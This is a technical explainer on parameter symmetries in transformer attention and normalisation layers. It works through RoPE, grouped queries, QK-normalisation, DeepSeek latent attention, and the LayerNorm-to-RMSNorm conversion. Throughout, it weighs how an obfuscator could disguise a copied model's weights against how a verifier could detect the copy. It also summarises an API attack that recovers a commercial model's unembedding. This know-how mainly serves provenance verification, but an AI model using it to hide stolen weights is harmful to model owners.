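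The list is also complete, under the same conditions as before. This is our derivation, not a published result. Writing out each shared matrix once per query head turns the layer into an ordinary one with some repeated matrices. By the theorem of Tran, Bui and colleagues, the heads of any two equivalent layers then pair up. With generic weights, different groups have unrelated key matrices, so query heads that share keys in one layer must also share them in the other. The same A must therefore apply to every query head in a group.

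Query heads can swap places within their group, and whole groups can swap places with each other. A Llama 3 layer has 8! × (4!)⁸ ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁵ such orderings, compared with 32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵ for 32 independent heads. Zhang and Goldstein's formula allows fewer because it reorders the query heads of every group in the same way, though they say their list leaves out some transformations.

Sharing keys helps a verifier because a single A, with 128 free numbers, must fit the changes in five matrices, four for queries and one for keys.

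*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (Horoi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses the group rule to align two models derived from Llama-3.1-8B before copying reasoning skills from one to the other. It computes one rotation per group for queries and keys and another for values. Aligning the weights before the transfer raised the average score on six benchmarks from 63.3% to 64.4%. But the formula for queries and keys searches over all orthogonal matrices, most of which don't commute with RoPE, so the alignment can change what the model computes. The damage was probably small here, because both models descend from the same base model and the best rotation should be close to the identity.

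A weight change that preserves a model's function exactly can still affect later training. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, rescaled the weights of a 123.8-million-parameter model with grouped queries and RoPE, using factors that grew with depth. This changed the validation loss by less than 7.4 × 10⁻⁵. After 5,000 more training steps with a fresh optimiser, the rescaled model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the model that was not rescaled. Rescaling each pair of matrices to equal norms at the restart and every 50 steps afterwards brought the perplexity back to 20.85.

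An obfuscator who rescales weights at random may therefore hand over a copy that is harder to fine-tune. A verifier can apply the same balancing to both files, which removes any overall scale factor moved between queries and keys. An imbalance doesn't prove tampering, because ordinary training made the query and key norms differ by a factor of up to about six in deep layers of Pythia 410M, an open research model.

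### Normalised queries and keys

Query-key normalisation applies RMSNorm to each query and key before the dot product, which keeps attention scores from growing uncontrollably during training. Alibaba's Qwen3 models do this before RoPE, separately for each head. Their code gives each layer one list of query gains and one list of key gains, each with one entry per head coordinate, so all heads in the layer share the gains. *QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as the common one.

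This normalisation gives the weights an extra freedom of scale. As *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) points out, dividing a vector by its length makes all its positive rescalings indistinguishable. W_Q and W_K can therefore each take any positive scale, whereas without normalisation one has to shrink when the other grows. Kim writes that this normalisation removes the free scale between queries and keys, but it only stops that scale from affecting the scores.

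The rest of the answer is a derivation, not a published result. Let D_q and D_k be the diagonal matrices of query and key gains, and let ρ(z) be the root mean square of z. The score at distance τ is qᵀD_qR(τ)D_k k / (ρ(q)ρ(k)). Suppose an obfuscator replaces W_Q with AW_Q, W_K with CW_K, and the gains with D_q′ and D_k′.

1. The numerator is linear in q, so the new score can match the old one for all q only if ρ(Aq)/ρ(q) is the same for every q. A must then be a scale times an orthogonal matrix O. By the same argument, C is a scale times an orthogonal matrix P. Both scales cancel.
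2. What remains is OᵀD_q′R(τ)D_k′P = D_qR(τ)D_k for every τ. This is the equation for an ordinary RoPE head, with D_q′OD_q⁻¹ in the role of A. So D_q′O = ZD_q, where Z commutes with the rotary matrices and is a scaled rotation in each plane.
3. The rows of D_q′O are at right angles to each other, so the rows of ZD_q must be too. In a plane with gains g₁ and g₂ that Z turns by α, their dot product is proportional to (g₁² − g₂²) sin α cos α. If the gains differ in size, α has to be a multiple of 90 degrees. The key gains give the same condition.

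Unequal gains in query-key normalisation can make a head's scores change when its queries and keys are rotated together. Suppose a head has a single plane, with query (1, 0) and gains (1, 1), and key (0, 1) and gains (1, 2). The score at distance 0 is 0. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, RMSNorm returns (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the gains turn the key into (−1, 2), and the score becomes 1. Models usually start training with all gains equal to 1, so rotating both vectors by any angle leaves the scores unchanged, but this stops being true as the gains drift apart.

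Three kinds of change survive in each plane:

- A half turn flips the sign of both coordinates in W_Q and W_K and leaves the gains alone, so each head can do it independently. Query heads that share keys have to flip together.
- A quarter turn swaps the two coordinates and flips one sign, and the two gains have to swap as well. In Qwen3, where heads share gains, the whole layer has to make the same quarter turn.
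- A gain trade multiplies the plane's key gains by some number and divides its query gains by it. With heads of 128 coordinates, this leaves 64 free numbers for a whole Qwen3 layer.

An obfuscator can also flip the signs of one gain and the matching row of W_Q or W_K in every head, but a negative gain would look odd in a file where the others are positive.

Zhang and Goldstein list the weight symmetries of a model with grouped queries, RoPE and query-key normalisation, and they wrongly allow an independent sign for each coordinate. Independent signs are compatible with the normalisation, but flipping only one coordinate of a plane is a reflection, which RoPE rules out. With the gains fixed, the two coordinates can only be flipped together. The theorem in *FPTQuant* contains the same mistake.

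Rescaling W_Q or W_K, like any rescaling under RMSNorm, is an exact symmetry only in the textbook formula, which omits the small constant that implementations add to the mean square. Hugging Face's default configuration for Qwen3 sets this constant to 10⁻⁶. If a head's queries have a root mean square of 1, doubling W_Q changes the normalised queries by less than one part in a million. Dividing W_Q by 1,000 makes the mean square equal to the constant, so the normalised queries become 29% shorter. Half turns, quarter turns and gain trades are unaffected because they don't change the root mean square that RMSNorm computes.

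The derivation treats one head at a time, and Tran and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover normalised queries, so neither rules out further symmetries that involve several heads at once.

Normalisation makes matching much easier for a verifier. If nobody has changed the coordinates of the residual stream, the rows of W_K in a Qwen3 copy have to equal the original rows up to one scale per head, sign flips and swaps within planes. Angles between unnormalised keys are therefore properties of the model. Angles between the keys stored in memory are not, because those keys include the gains, and a gain trade stretches some planes more than others.

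### One norm for the whole layer

Some models compute one root mean square over the queries of all heads. *SwiftQK* (2026) reports that recent open model series use this layerwise form. One example is the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, which applies RMSNorm to queries and keys, according to Hugging Face's documentation. In the code of vLLM, an open-source program for running models, OLMo 2's query norm spans the full hidden width, so each coordinate of each head has its own gain.

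When heads share a divisor, doubling one head's queries changes the divisor for every head and increases that head's share of the total. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) similarly points out that dividing by a shared root mean square doesn't cancel the size of an individual head's queries. Repeating the derivation above gives one scale for the layer's whole W_Q and one for its whole W_K, instead of separate scales for each head. But each head can make its own quarter turns and gain trades, because it doesn't share gains with the others. A head with 128 coordinates and its own keys has 64 free numbers of this kind.

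### Heads that rotate only some coordinates

Some models apply RoPE to only part of each query and key. EleutherAI's Pythia models rotate a quarter of each head's coordinates, and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 models, released in 2025, rotate half.

An unrotated pair of coordinates can be treated as a plane with zero frequency. Yao and colleagues found that planes with the same frequency can mix through any invertible complex matrix. These matrices preserve the direction of rotation, which is defined for any angle strictly between zero and a half turn. Unrotated coordinates have no direction to preserve, so they can mix through any invertible real matrix, which has twice as many free real parameters. Rotated and unrotated coordinates can't mix with each other because their frequencies differ.

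A head with r rotated coordinates out of n therefore has r + (n − r)² free numbers for its queries and keys. Pythia 410M rotates 16 of the 64 coordinates in each head, so each head has 16 + 48² = 2,320 free numbers. It would have 64 if RoPE rotated every coordinate and 4,096 without RoPE. The unrotated part thus restores much of the freedom that RoPE takes away, and an obfuscator can scramble three-quarters of the query and key rows of a Pythia head as freely as in GPT-2.

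Query-key normalisation removes most of this freedom again. In the unrotated part, only the product of a coordinate's query gain and key gain affects the scores, so each coordinate's query gain can be multiplied by a factor if its key gain is divided by the same factor. If these products all differ, the only other allowed changes are to permute the coordinates together with their gains or flip their signs. Each sign can flip independently because RoPE doesn't act on these coordinates.

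### DeepSeek's latent attention

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves memory by storing a short vector for each token instead of full keys and values. In DeepSeek-V3, a matrix W_D compresses the 7,168-dimensional residual stream to a 512-dimensional latent vector c. Each of the 128 heads computes its value and a 128-dimensional content key from c. RoPE doesn't rotate the content keys. Position enters through a separate 64-dimensional rotary key, which the layer computes directly from the residual stream and shares among all heads. The layer computes queries from a different latent vector, with 1,536 dimensions. Each attention score is the sum of a content part and a rotary part.

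The symmetries follow from the rules above, though the count is again a derivation:

- Each head can change its content queries and keys by any invertible A, which gives 128² = 16,384 free numbers, as in a plain head.
- All heads share the rotary key, so they have to share one A for it. It consists of a scaled rotation in each of the 32 planes and has 64 free numbers for the whole layer.
- Each head can change its values by any invertible B, for another 16,384.
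- The latent vectors can change basis too, because only matrices read them.

If nothing acted on the latent c, we could replace W_D with LW_D for any invertible 512-by-512 matrix L and multiply L⁻¹ into the matrices that compute keys and values from c. But EasyDeL, an open-source library with its own implementation of DeepSeek-V3, lists a normalisation layer for each of the two latents. These are RMSNorms, so L has to be orthogonal up to an overall scale factor, and the freedom to rescale is exact only in the textbook formula for RMSNorm.

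The gains on the latents don't restrict L any further, unlike the gains on queries and keys. The matrix W_up follows the gains D, and replacing it with W_up D Lᵀ D′⁻¹ cancels any orthogonal L and any new nonzero gains D′. RoPE follows the gains on a normalised query, and it has no weights to absorb the change. The key-value latent therefore has 130,816 free parameters for the rotation and 512 for the gains, and the query latent has 1,180,416 in total.

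A DeepSeek-V3 layer thus has about 5.5 million free numbers in its attention weights, of which 4.2 million belong to the heads. RoPE restricts only the 64 numbers of the shared rotary key. DeepSeek-V3's files store W_D and the projection for the rotary key as a single matrix with 576 rows, so an obfuscator must apply L only to the 512 rows that belong to the latent.

Han and colleagues propose adding query-key normalisation to this design. They show that all of the content keys' gains can move to the query side without changing the scores. The allowed choices of A for each head's content part would then shrink from any invertible matrix to sign flips, plus reorderings that all heads make together if they share gains. Han and colleagues trained only 400-million-parameter models this way, so their results don't show whether the design works at the scale of DeepSeek's models.

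### Biases

Some models add a learned bias vector after W_Q, W_K and W_V. Alibaba's Qwen2 models did, and Qwen3 dropped these biases when it added query-key normalisation. A bias removes no symmetry, because it can be transformed along with its matrix. If W_Q becomes AW_Q and the query bias b becomes Ab, the whole query is still multiplied by A. Kim notes that rescaling the matrix but not the bias generally changes the model's output, so an obfuscator who forgets the bias will usually break the copy. A verifier can also check whether the same A maps the original bias to the copy's bias.

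RoPE reduces the extra freedom that biases bring. GPT-2's key biases can take any values without changing the model's output, but with RoPE a key bias b adds qᵀR(τ)b to the score, which varies with distance, so its value affects the output. In the unrotated part of a partly rotated head, the key bias can again take any value, unless the model normalises its keys. Qwen2's value biases can't be changed freely, because its attention layers have no output bias to cancel the change.

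### The variants side by side

The counts below cover only queries and keys, in heads with 128 coordinates. DeepSeek-V3's heads also have 64 rotary coordinates. In every row, the value side has 16,384 free numbers per value head. The counts exclude overall scales that are exact symmetries only in the textbook formula for RMSNorm.

| Variant | Allowed A | Free numbers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RoPE (GPT-2 style) | any invertible matrix | 16,384 per head | proved |
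| RoPE (first LLaMA) | a scaled rotation in each plane | 128 per head | proved |
| RoPE with shared keys (Llama 3) | the same, with one A per group | 128 per group | rule published, completeness derived |
| RoPE, each head normalised (Qwen3) | half turns; quarter turns by the whole layer | 0 per head, 64 gain trades per layer | derived |
| RoPE, whole layer normalised (OLMo 2) | half and quarter turns | 64 gain trades per head | derived |
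| Half of each head rotated, no normalisation | scaled rotations on one half, any invertible matrix on the other | 4,160 per head | derived |
| Latent attention (DeepSeek-V3) | any invertible matrix on content keys, one shared set of scaled rotations on the rotary key | 16,384 per head, 64 per layer, plus 1,311,744 per layer in the latents | derived |

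## Why does LayerNorm block rotations of the residual stream, and what does conversion to RMSNorm change?

A change to the coordinates of the residual stream affects the whole model, because every component that reads from or writes to the stream uses them, whereas a change to a head's queries or values stays inside that head. The change of coordinates must also be compatible with every normalisation layer. RMSNorm allows all rotations and reflections. LayerNorm blocks most rotations because it first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which a rotation usually changes. A LayerNorm model can be rotated freely once it is converted to RMSNorm. The conversion is exact, but it changes the weights in a way that no rotation can undo.

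For simplicity, we assume for now that every gain is 1. The next section covers learned gains, tied embeddings and norms placed after a sublayer.

### One rotation for the whole model

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proved that any orthogonal matrix U can be applied to the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer without changing the function the model computes, provided the weights change to match. Every writer W in the model becomes UW, and every reader W becomes WU⁻¹, which equals WUᵀ because U is orthogonal. A writer's bias b becomes Ub, and reader biases don't change.

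Only the normalisation between writers and readers could break this rule. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length. U preserves length, so normalising Ux gives U times the original normalised vector, and the readers' Uᵀ cancels U.

A general invertible matrix U fails at RMSNorm. Suppose U doubles the first of two coordinates and the weights that read the stream halve it again. RMSNorm leaves the stream vector (1, 1) unchanged. After the doubling, it receives (2, 1) and returns (1.265, 0.632). Halving the first coordinate gives (0.632, 0.632), which is too small by a factor of 0.632. For the stream vector (1, 0), the factor is 0.5. Because the factor depends on the input, no fixed matrix can correct it for every input. As with normalised queries, the factor is the same for every input only if U is orthogonal up to an overall scale.

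*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out that the small constant that makes rescaling inexact in real code does not affect the symmetry under an orthogonal U, because a rotation leaves the mean square unchanged. The paper describes an attack that recovers a commercial model's unembedding matrix through its public interface, and proves that the attacker can never recover the matrix exactly because models with different U give identical outputs.

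*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) used the symmetry on LLaMA-2, choosing U to be a randomised Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. This U spreads each coordinate of the stream evenly over all coordinates, which removes the few very large activations that make 4-bit rounding difficult.

### Where the mean gets in the way

LayerNorm without its gain and bias is RMSNorm applied to Mx, where M = I − 11ᵀ/d and 1 is the vector of d ones. Multiplying by M subtracts the mean from every coordinate. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes this as removing the component of the vector along the all-ones direction. LayerNorm therefore treats that direction differently from the others, while RMSNorm treats all directions the same.

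A quarter turn of the first two coordinates sends (a, b, c) to (−b, a, c), so it sends the residual stream vector x = (2, 0, 1) to (0, 2, 1).

| | Turn first, then normalise | Normalise first, then turn |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | (0, 1.549, 0.775) | (0, 1.549, 0.775) |
| LayerNorm | (−1.225, 1.225, 0) | (1.225, 1.225, 0) |

RMSNorm gives the same vector either way. With LayerNorm the two disagree, and the readers' Uᵀ no longer undoes the turn.

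Correcting the readers with a different invertible matrix wouldn't help. The vectors (2, 0, 1) and (3, 1, 2) differ by (1, 1, 1), so LayerNorm returns (1.225, −1.225, 0) for both. After the quarter turn they become (0, 2, 1) and (−1, 3, 2), and LayerNorm returns (−1.225, 1.225, 0) for the first and (−1.373, 0.981, 0.392) for the second. Since these outputs now differ, no single invertible matrix can map both back to the original output.

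Adding a multiple of the all-ones vector to x doesn't change LayerNorm's output, and this must remain true after the change of coordinates. The exact condition is therefore that U sends the all-ones vector to a multiple of itself, and the multiple must be 1 or −1 because U preserves length. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* imposes the same condition in its proof for LayerNorm models. In the supplement to their Transformer-NFN paper, Tran and colleagues express it in terms of entries, stating that the matrices that commute with LayerNorm are the orthogonal ones whose rows and columns all have the same sum.

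Gong and colleagues state a weaker condition in their optimiser paper, that a shared rotation is an exact symmetry for RMSNorm and for LayerNorm with unit gains. The example above has unit gains and fails, so the LayerNorm claim must also account for the centering step.

### How much LayerNorm really blocks

LayerNorm still allows some rotations. In three dimensions, it commutes with any rotation about the axis (1, 1, 1). For example, a half turn about that axis sends (2, 0, 1) to (0, 2, 1), the same vector that the quarter turn produced, and LayerNorm then returns (−1.225, 1.225, 0). Applying LayerNorm first gives (1.225, −1.225, 0), which the half turn also sends to (−1.225, 1.225, 0), so the two orders agree this time.

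In d dimensions, the rotations that keep the all-ones direction fixed can rotate the other d − 1 dimensions in any way. They have (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 free parameters, only d − 1 fewer than the d(d − 1)/2 for all rotations.

| Normalisation | Allowed U | Free numbers for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| none | any invertible matrix | 16,777,216 |
| RMSNorm | any orthogonal matrix | 8,386,560 |
| LayerNorm | orthogonal, and sends the all-ones vector to plus or minus itself | 8,382,465 |

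LayerNorm therefore removes 4,095 of the rotation group's 8,386,560 dimensions, about 0.05%. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses the remaining rotations to extend a symmetry argument about training to models with LayerNorm. A vector's mean and standard deviation depend only on its inner products with the all-ones vector and with itself. The paper's rotations act on zero-mean parts of the stream, so they change neither quantity.

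Although the difference in dimension is small, a rotation that an obfuscator picks at random is almost never an exact symmetry under LayerNorm, because it almost never keeps the all-ones direction fixed. The size of the resulting error depends on the model. After a random rotation, the component of a 4,096-dimensional vector along the all-ones direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of the vector's length, so LayerNorm wrongly removes very little. Gong and colleagues tested this on a randomly initialised transformer with about a million weights. A shared rotation left the next-token probabilities essentially unchanged with RMSNorm and changed them very slightly with LayerNorm. Giving every matrix its own rotation changed them much more.

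A trained model can react far more strongly than a small untrained one, as GPT-2 did to Sweeney's independent sign flips, which are orthogonal but move the all-ones vector. One likely reason is that a LayerNorm model can accumulate a large component along the all-ones vector without affecting its output, because LayerNorm always removes that component. Gupta and colleagues measured an average angle of 101.48 degrees between the all-ones vector and the hidden states of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, so this component is typically about a fifth of a state's length. If U moves the all-ones direction, LayerNorm no longer fully removes the component, and what remains reaches the layers that read the residual stream. Approximate invariance in a small untrained network is therefore poor evidence about a trained one.

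### The direction nobody reads

Subtracting the mean also gives LayerNorm models a symmetry that RMSNorm models lack. If a writer matrix adds a multiple of the all-ones vector to the stream, the next LayerNorm subtracts it. Any number can therefore be added to each column of a writer matrix, independently of the other columns, and the model's output stays exactly the same. The small constant inside the normalisation doesn't break this symmetry, because the shift doesn't change the standard deviation.

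The smallest GPT-2 has 768 stream coordinates. In each layer, W_O has 768 columns and W_down has 3,072, which makes 46,080 free numbers across the 12 layers. The position embeddings add 1,024, and the 24 bias vectors on the writers add 24. The token embeddings would add another 50,257, but GPT-2 also uses that matrix as its unembedding, and the next section covers tied weights.

The readers have a matching freedom, though this is a derivation and not a published result. With unit gains, the normalised vector always sums to zero, so adding the same number to every entry of a reader's row doesn't change the row's output. For the normalised vector (1.225, −1.225, 0), the rows (1, 2, 3) and (6, 7, 8) both give −1.225. With learned gains γ, the number added to each entry must be proportional to 1/γ for that coordinate, and the reader's bias must change to cancel a constant that comes from LayerNorm's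 bias. GPT-2's attention and MLP readers have such biases. In the smallest model, these readers have 5,376 rows per layer, and one free number per row gives 64,512 across the 12 layers.

One coordinate of a LayerNorm model's stream is therefore redundant, because when a vector's coordinates sum to zero, the last one is minus the sum of the others. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) shows that a LayerNorm transformer of width d is equivalent to a transformer of width d − 1 with a modified RMSNorm.

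A verifier who compares two LayerNorm files directly could mistake a difference in the means of their writer columns for a difference in what the models compute. Subtracting the mean from every writer column in both files removes this discrepancy.

### Converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm

*SliceGPT* needed arbitrary rotations for models such as Meta's OPT, which use LayerNorm. The method compresses a model by rotating its stream so that the least important directions line up with single coordinates, and then deleting those coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore convert LayerNorm models first, by moving each of its linear steps into a neighbouring matrix:

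1. Fold the gain and bias into the readers. A reader W with bias b receives γ ⊙ y + β, where y is the normalised vector. Replacing W by W diag(γ) and b by b + Wβ gives the same result from y alone. The stored gains become 1 and the stored biases 0.
2. Fold the centering into the writers. Every writer W becomes MW, and so do the embeddings. Writer biases have to be centered in the same way.
3. Replace LayerNorm by RMSNorm.

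The second step works because the stream is a sum and M is linear, so centering every term centers the total. Suppose the embedding contributes (3, 2, 1) and the first block adds (−1, −2, 0), which gives the earlier (2, 0, 1). The centered terms are (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, 1), and they sum to (1, −1, 0), which equals M(2, 0, 1). The stream now has mean zero at every point, so LayerNorm's subtraction would change nothing, and RMSNorm gives the same output as LayerNorm, (1.225, −1.225, 0).

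After the conversion to RMSNorm, any orthogonal U is a symmetry. The quarter turn that failed under LayerNorm sends the stream vector (1, −1, 0) to (1, 1, 0), which RMSNorm scales to (1.225, 1.225, 0). This is the original output, (1.225, −1.225, 0), after the same quarter turn, and the weights that read from the stream undo the turn.

The conversion adds no computation at run time, because all the products can be computed in advance. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* recommends a similar conversion to save computation, since the model no longer calculates means.

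### What the conversion leaves behind

Once rotated, the converted model no longer works correctly with code for its original architecture. Given the stream vector (1, 1, 0), GPT-2 code would apply LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of 2/3 and returns (0.707, 0.707, −1.414), whereas RMSNorm returns (1.225, 1.225, 0). The model file has to declare RMSNorm and include a bias on every reader to hold the folded β, including the unembedding, which has no bias in GPT-2. An obfuscator therefore has to ship the model with custom code or under the name of another architecture.

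The weights also show where the model came from. The argument below is a derivation, and no published work on conversion describes it as a test.

- After step 2, every column of every writer sums to zero. In symbols, 1ᵀMW = 0 for each writer W.
- After a rotation, the writers are UMW. The vector U1 is at right angles to all their columns, because (U1)ᵀUMW = 1ᵀUᵀUMW = 1ᵀMW = 0.
- So all writers share one null direction, a direction in which none of them ever writes. The rotation moves it from 1 to U1 but can't remove it.

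Generic RMSNorm weights have no direction that is orthogonal to the columns of every writer, because the embedding matrix alone has tens of thousands of columns, which normally span the whole stream. A verifier can put all the writers of a suspect RMSNorm model side by side and compute the singular values of the combined matrix. If the smallest is zero up to rounding error, no writer has a component in some direction, and the model probably began as a LayerNorm model.

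A poorly chosen rotation makes the null direction left by conversion easy to see. The first row of the plain Hadamard matrix has equal entries, so it adds up the coordinates of each writer column, and in a converted model that sum is zero. Rotating a converted GPT-J, a LayerNorm model with 4,096 coordinates, by this matrix would therefore make the first row of every writer all zeros. The random signs in QuaRot's version would hide the null direction by spreading it across all the coordinates, but it would still be detectable from the singular values.

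The obfuscator can't hide the null direction U1 by adding noise to the stream along it, because RMSNorm has no centering step to remove the noise, which would change the root mean square and therefore the output. It can give the weights that read from the stream any values along U1, since the stream never has a component there. It can also rotate the null direction onto the last coordinate, delete that coordinate and rescale slightly. This leaves an ordinary RMSNorm model without the defect, but with width d − 1, and a GPT-2 copy with 767 coordinates would look odd. Fine-tuning the converted model can also blur the trace of the null direction, because nothing in an RMSNorm model keeps the component along U1 at zero.

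LayerNorm's trace can also be detected without access to the weights. With a final LayerNorm, the inputs to the unembedding lie in a (d − 1)-dimensional plane, which the bias shifts away from the origin. Subtracting one output's logits from all the others removes the shift and leaves only d − 1 independent directions, compared with d for RMSNorm. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* uses the resulting drop in the d-th singular value to tell the two norms apart. To check for false positives, the paper also tests Gopher-7B, which combines RMSNorm with biases, and finds no drop. Since a converted model gives the same logits as the original, the test should still detect LayerNorm even when the model file lists RMSNorm.

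### Do RMSNorm models center themselves?

This evidence would be weaker if models trained with RMSNorm ended up with zero-mean streams anyway, and there are signs that they come close. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the hidden states and the all-ones vector, which is a right angle when the mean is zero.

| Model | Norm | Average angle before normalisation |
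|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 90.01° ± 0.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 89.47° ± 0.15 |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.74° ± 1.68 |
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.48° ± 3.20 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that subtracting the mean is redundant, as Zhang and Sennrich suspected when they introduced RMSNorm. They concede that an average angle near 90 degrees is unsurprising, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The spread is more informative, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions would scatter by about 0.9 degrees. If the reported spread of 0.15 degrees describes individual tokens, the Llama models stay closer to zero mean than random directions would. This is suggestive, but it rests on two models from one family and doesn't show that training pushes the mean towards zero.

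The Llama-2 average corresponds to a small but nonzero component, about 0.9% of the state's length, which RMSNorm passes on to the readers, and they may use it. Llama models therefore don't have LayerNorm's extra freedom, and their small means shouldn't trigger the null-direction test, which looks for a component at the level of rounding error. The GPT-2 XL figure is a reason to fold in M when replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm. Otherwise, a component about a fifth of each state's length would reach readers that had never received it.

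### Why each layer can't have its own rotation

Every layer has its own A and B inside the heads, but the whole model must share one U for the residual stream. This is because skip connections carry the stream past each sublayer so that the sublayer's output can be added to it.

Suppose the stream enters a sublayer in its original coordinates and should leave rotated by a quarter turn. If the stream is (1, 0) and the sublayer adds (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1), which the rotation takes to (−1, 1). The sublayer can rotate its own contribution from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), but the skip connection still adds (1, 0) unrotated, so the sum is (0, 0). To get (−1, 1), the model has to rotate the skipped vector too. In general, if the coordinates change from U to V, the skip connection needs the matrix VUᵀ.

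A sublayer can't correct a mismatch between the bases of different layers, because the correction would have to double when the residual stream doubles, while RMSNorm makes the sublayer's output the same for x and 2x. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues more generally that no non-linear branch can absorb such a mismatch, so the only remaining symmetry of this kind is a single change of basis shared by all layers, which the embedding and the output layer absorb.

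In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos and colleagues found that the important directions differ from block to block, so they gave each block its own rotation and put a new matrix on every skip connection. Unlike the other changes, these matrices can't be merged into existing weights. In a model the size of Llama-2-7B, with 4,096 coordinates and 64 skip connections, full-size matrices would add about 1.07 billion parameters, or 15% of the model. Deleting coordinates shrinks the matrices, and Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, note that their size scales with the square of the remaining width. Removing a quarter of the coordinates leaves matrices 56% as large.

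Gong and colleagues consider the case where a sublayer's output is much larger than the stream it joins. The stream then contributes little to the sum, so neighbouring layers can use different rotations with little error. In preliminary tests, their optimiser worked better with these different but linked rotations than with a single global one. An optimiser can tolerate the error, but an obfuscator who wants an exact copy in a standard file can't use the extra matrices and is left with a single U.

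A verifier can easily find a single U. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* estimates it for two separately trained models by stacking the weights along the residual path and solving for the best-fitting orthogonal matrix in closed form. For an exact copy of an RMSNorm model, the embedding matrix is enough to find U, because changes inside the heads or MLPs don't affect it. Llama-2-7B has 32,000 tokens, so its embedding gives 131,072,000 equations for the 8,386,560 free parameters in U. In a copy, all of these equations hold up to rounding, while two unrelated models would leave a large misfit.

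## Do the normalisation gains, tied embeddings and post-sublayer norms limit the rotations further?

The previous section assumed that every normalisation gain is 1. Trained models have unequal gains, and published results about them seem to contradict each other. Sweeney proves that a transformer with generic RMSNorm gains allows only signed permutations of the residual stream, which reorder its coordinates and flip some of their signs. Ashkboos et al. and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* both allow every rotation.

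Sweeney asks which changes leave the gains in place, while the other two papers merge the gains into neighbouring matrices. An obfuscator can do this too, so the gains of a model like Llama 2 don't limit its rotations. Gains do limit the rotations if the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, or if it normalises a sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream.

### Keeping the gains or absorbing them

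Let D be the diagonal matrix of one norm's gains, and let n(x) be the stream vector x divided by its root mean square. The norm returns D n(x). Rotating the stream by U turns n(x) into U n(x), so with new gains D′ the norm returns D′U n(x).

Sweeney requires the norm's output to rotate along with its input, so D′U = UD, or D′ = UDUᵀ. D′ must also stay diagonal, because the model file stores the gains as a list. If all the gains differ, D′ is diagonal only when U is a signed permutation, which sends each coordinate axis to an axis, possibly reversed. The gains move with their coordinates but keep their signs, because flipping a coordinate flips both the norm's input and its output.

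Every norm on the stream imposes this condition, so two coordinates can mix only if their gains are equal in every norm. LayerNorm's centering also rules out flipping the signs of only some coordinates. The remaining symmetries are reorderings of the coordinates and a sign flip of the whole stream.

The other two papers only require each reader to compute the same result as before. A reader W has to become a matrix W′ with W′D′U n(x) = WD n(x) for every x. The solution is

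W′ = W D Uᵀ D′⁻¹,

and it exists for every orthogonal U and every list of nonzero gains D′. The new reader has the same shape as the old one, and the gains are still a list of d numbers, so the copy fits the original file format. The three readers of an attention layer follow the same norm, so all of them take the same factor.

Suppose the norm on a two-dimensional stream has gains (1, 2) and a reader has the row (1, 1). For the stream vector (3, 1), the norm returns (1.342, 0.894) and the reader computes 2.236. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns the vector into (1.414, 2.828). If the gains stay at (1, 2), the norm returns (0.632, 2.530), and a reader with the row (−0.707, 1.061) computes 2.236 again. Rotating the gains as well would require off-diagonal entries, which a list of gains can't hold, so the change is made in the reader's weights instead.

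Ashkboos and colleagues set all the gains to 1, which is one choice of D′. An obfuscator can also keep the original gains or copy those of an unrelated model. Even without a rotation, the d gains of each norm can take any nonzero values, because rescaling the readers cancels the change. The stored gains of a Llama 2 copy are therefore no evidence of its origin, and a verifier should multiply them into the readers before comparing two files. In a LayerNorm model, the bias β becomes D′UD⁻¹β, and U must also preserve the all-ones direction.

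At the output end, observed logits can be used to check that only a rotation remains undetermined. After the final norm, the hidden states lie on a sphere, and the unembedding stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid of logits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* fits this ellipsoid to observed logits and recovers the unembedding, with the final gains merged into it, up to an orthogonal matrix. The method worked on the tiny Pythia-14M, but the compute it needs grows with up to the sixth power of the width, which rules it out for large models.

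*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga et al., 2026) removes unequal gains from the architecture to hide a user's text from the server running the language model. The user rotates the embeddings by a secret orthogonal matrix, and the server runs the rest of the model with weights rotated to match. RMSNorm with one gain per coordinate does not commute with rotations, so the method replaces the gains with a single number and fine-tunes the model. On GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity rose by only 0.4%, and the share of tokens an attacker could recover within ten guesses fell from over 35% to at most 1.3%.

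Llama didn't need this change for exactness, because the layers that read the norm's output could have absorbed the gains. But the single gain makes the norm itself commute with rotations, which is useful when no later layer can absorb the gains.

### Why some uses need the gains to stay put

Sweeney keeps the gains in place so that findings about individual coordinates can transfer between models. For example, someone might switch off ten coordinates of the stream and report their indices. After a dense rotation, the same intervention affects every coordinate. He proves that signed permutations are the only orthogonal matrices that always turn an edit of a few coordinates into an edit of the same number.

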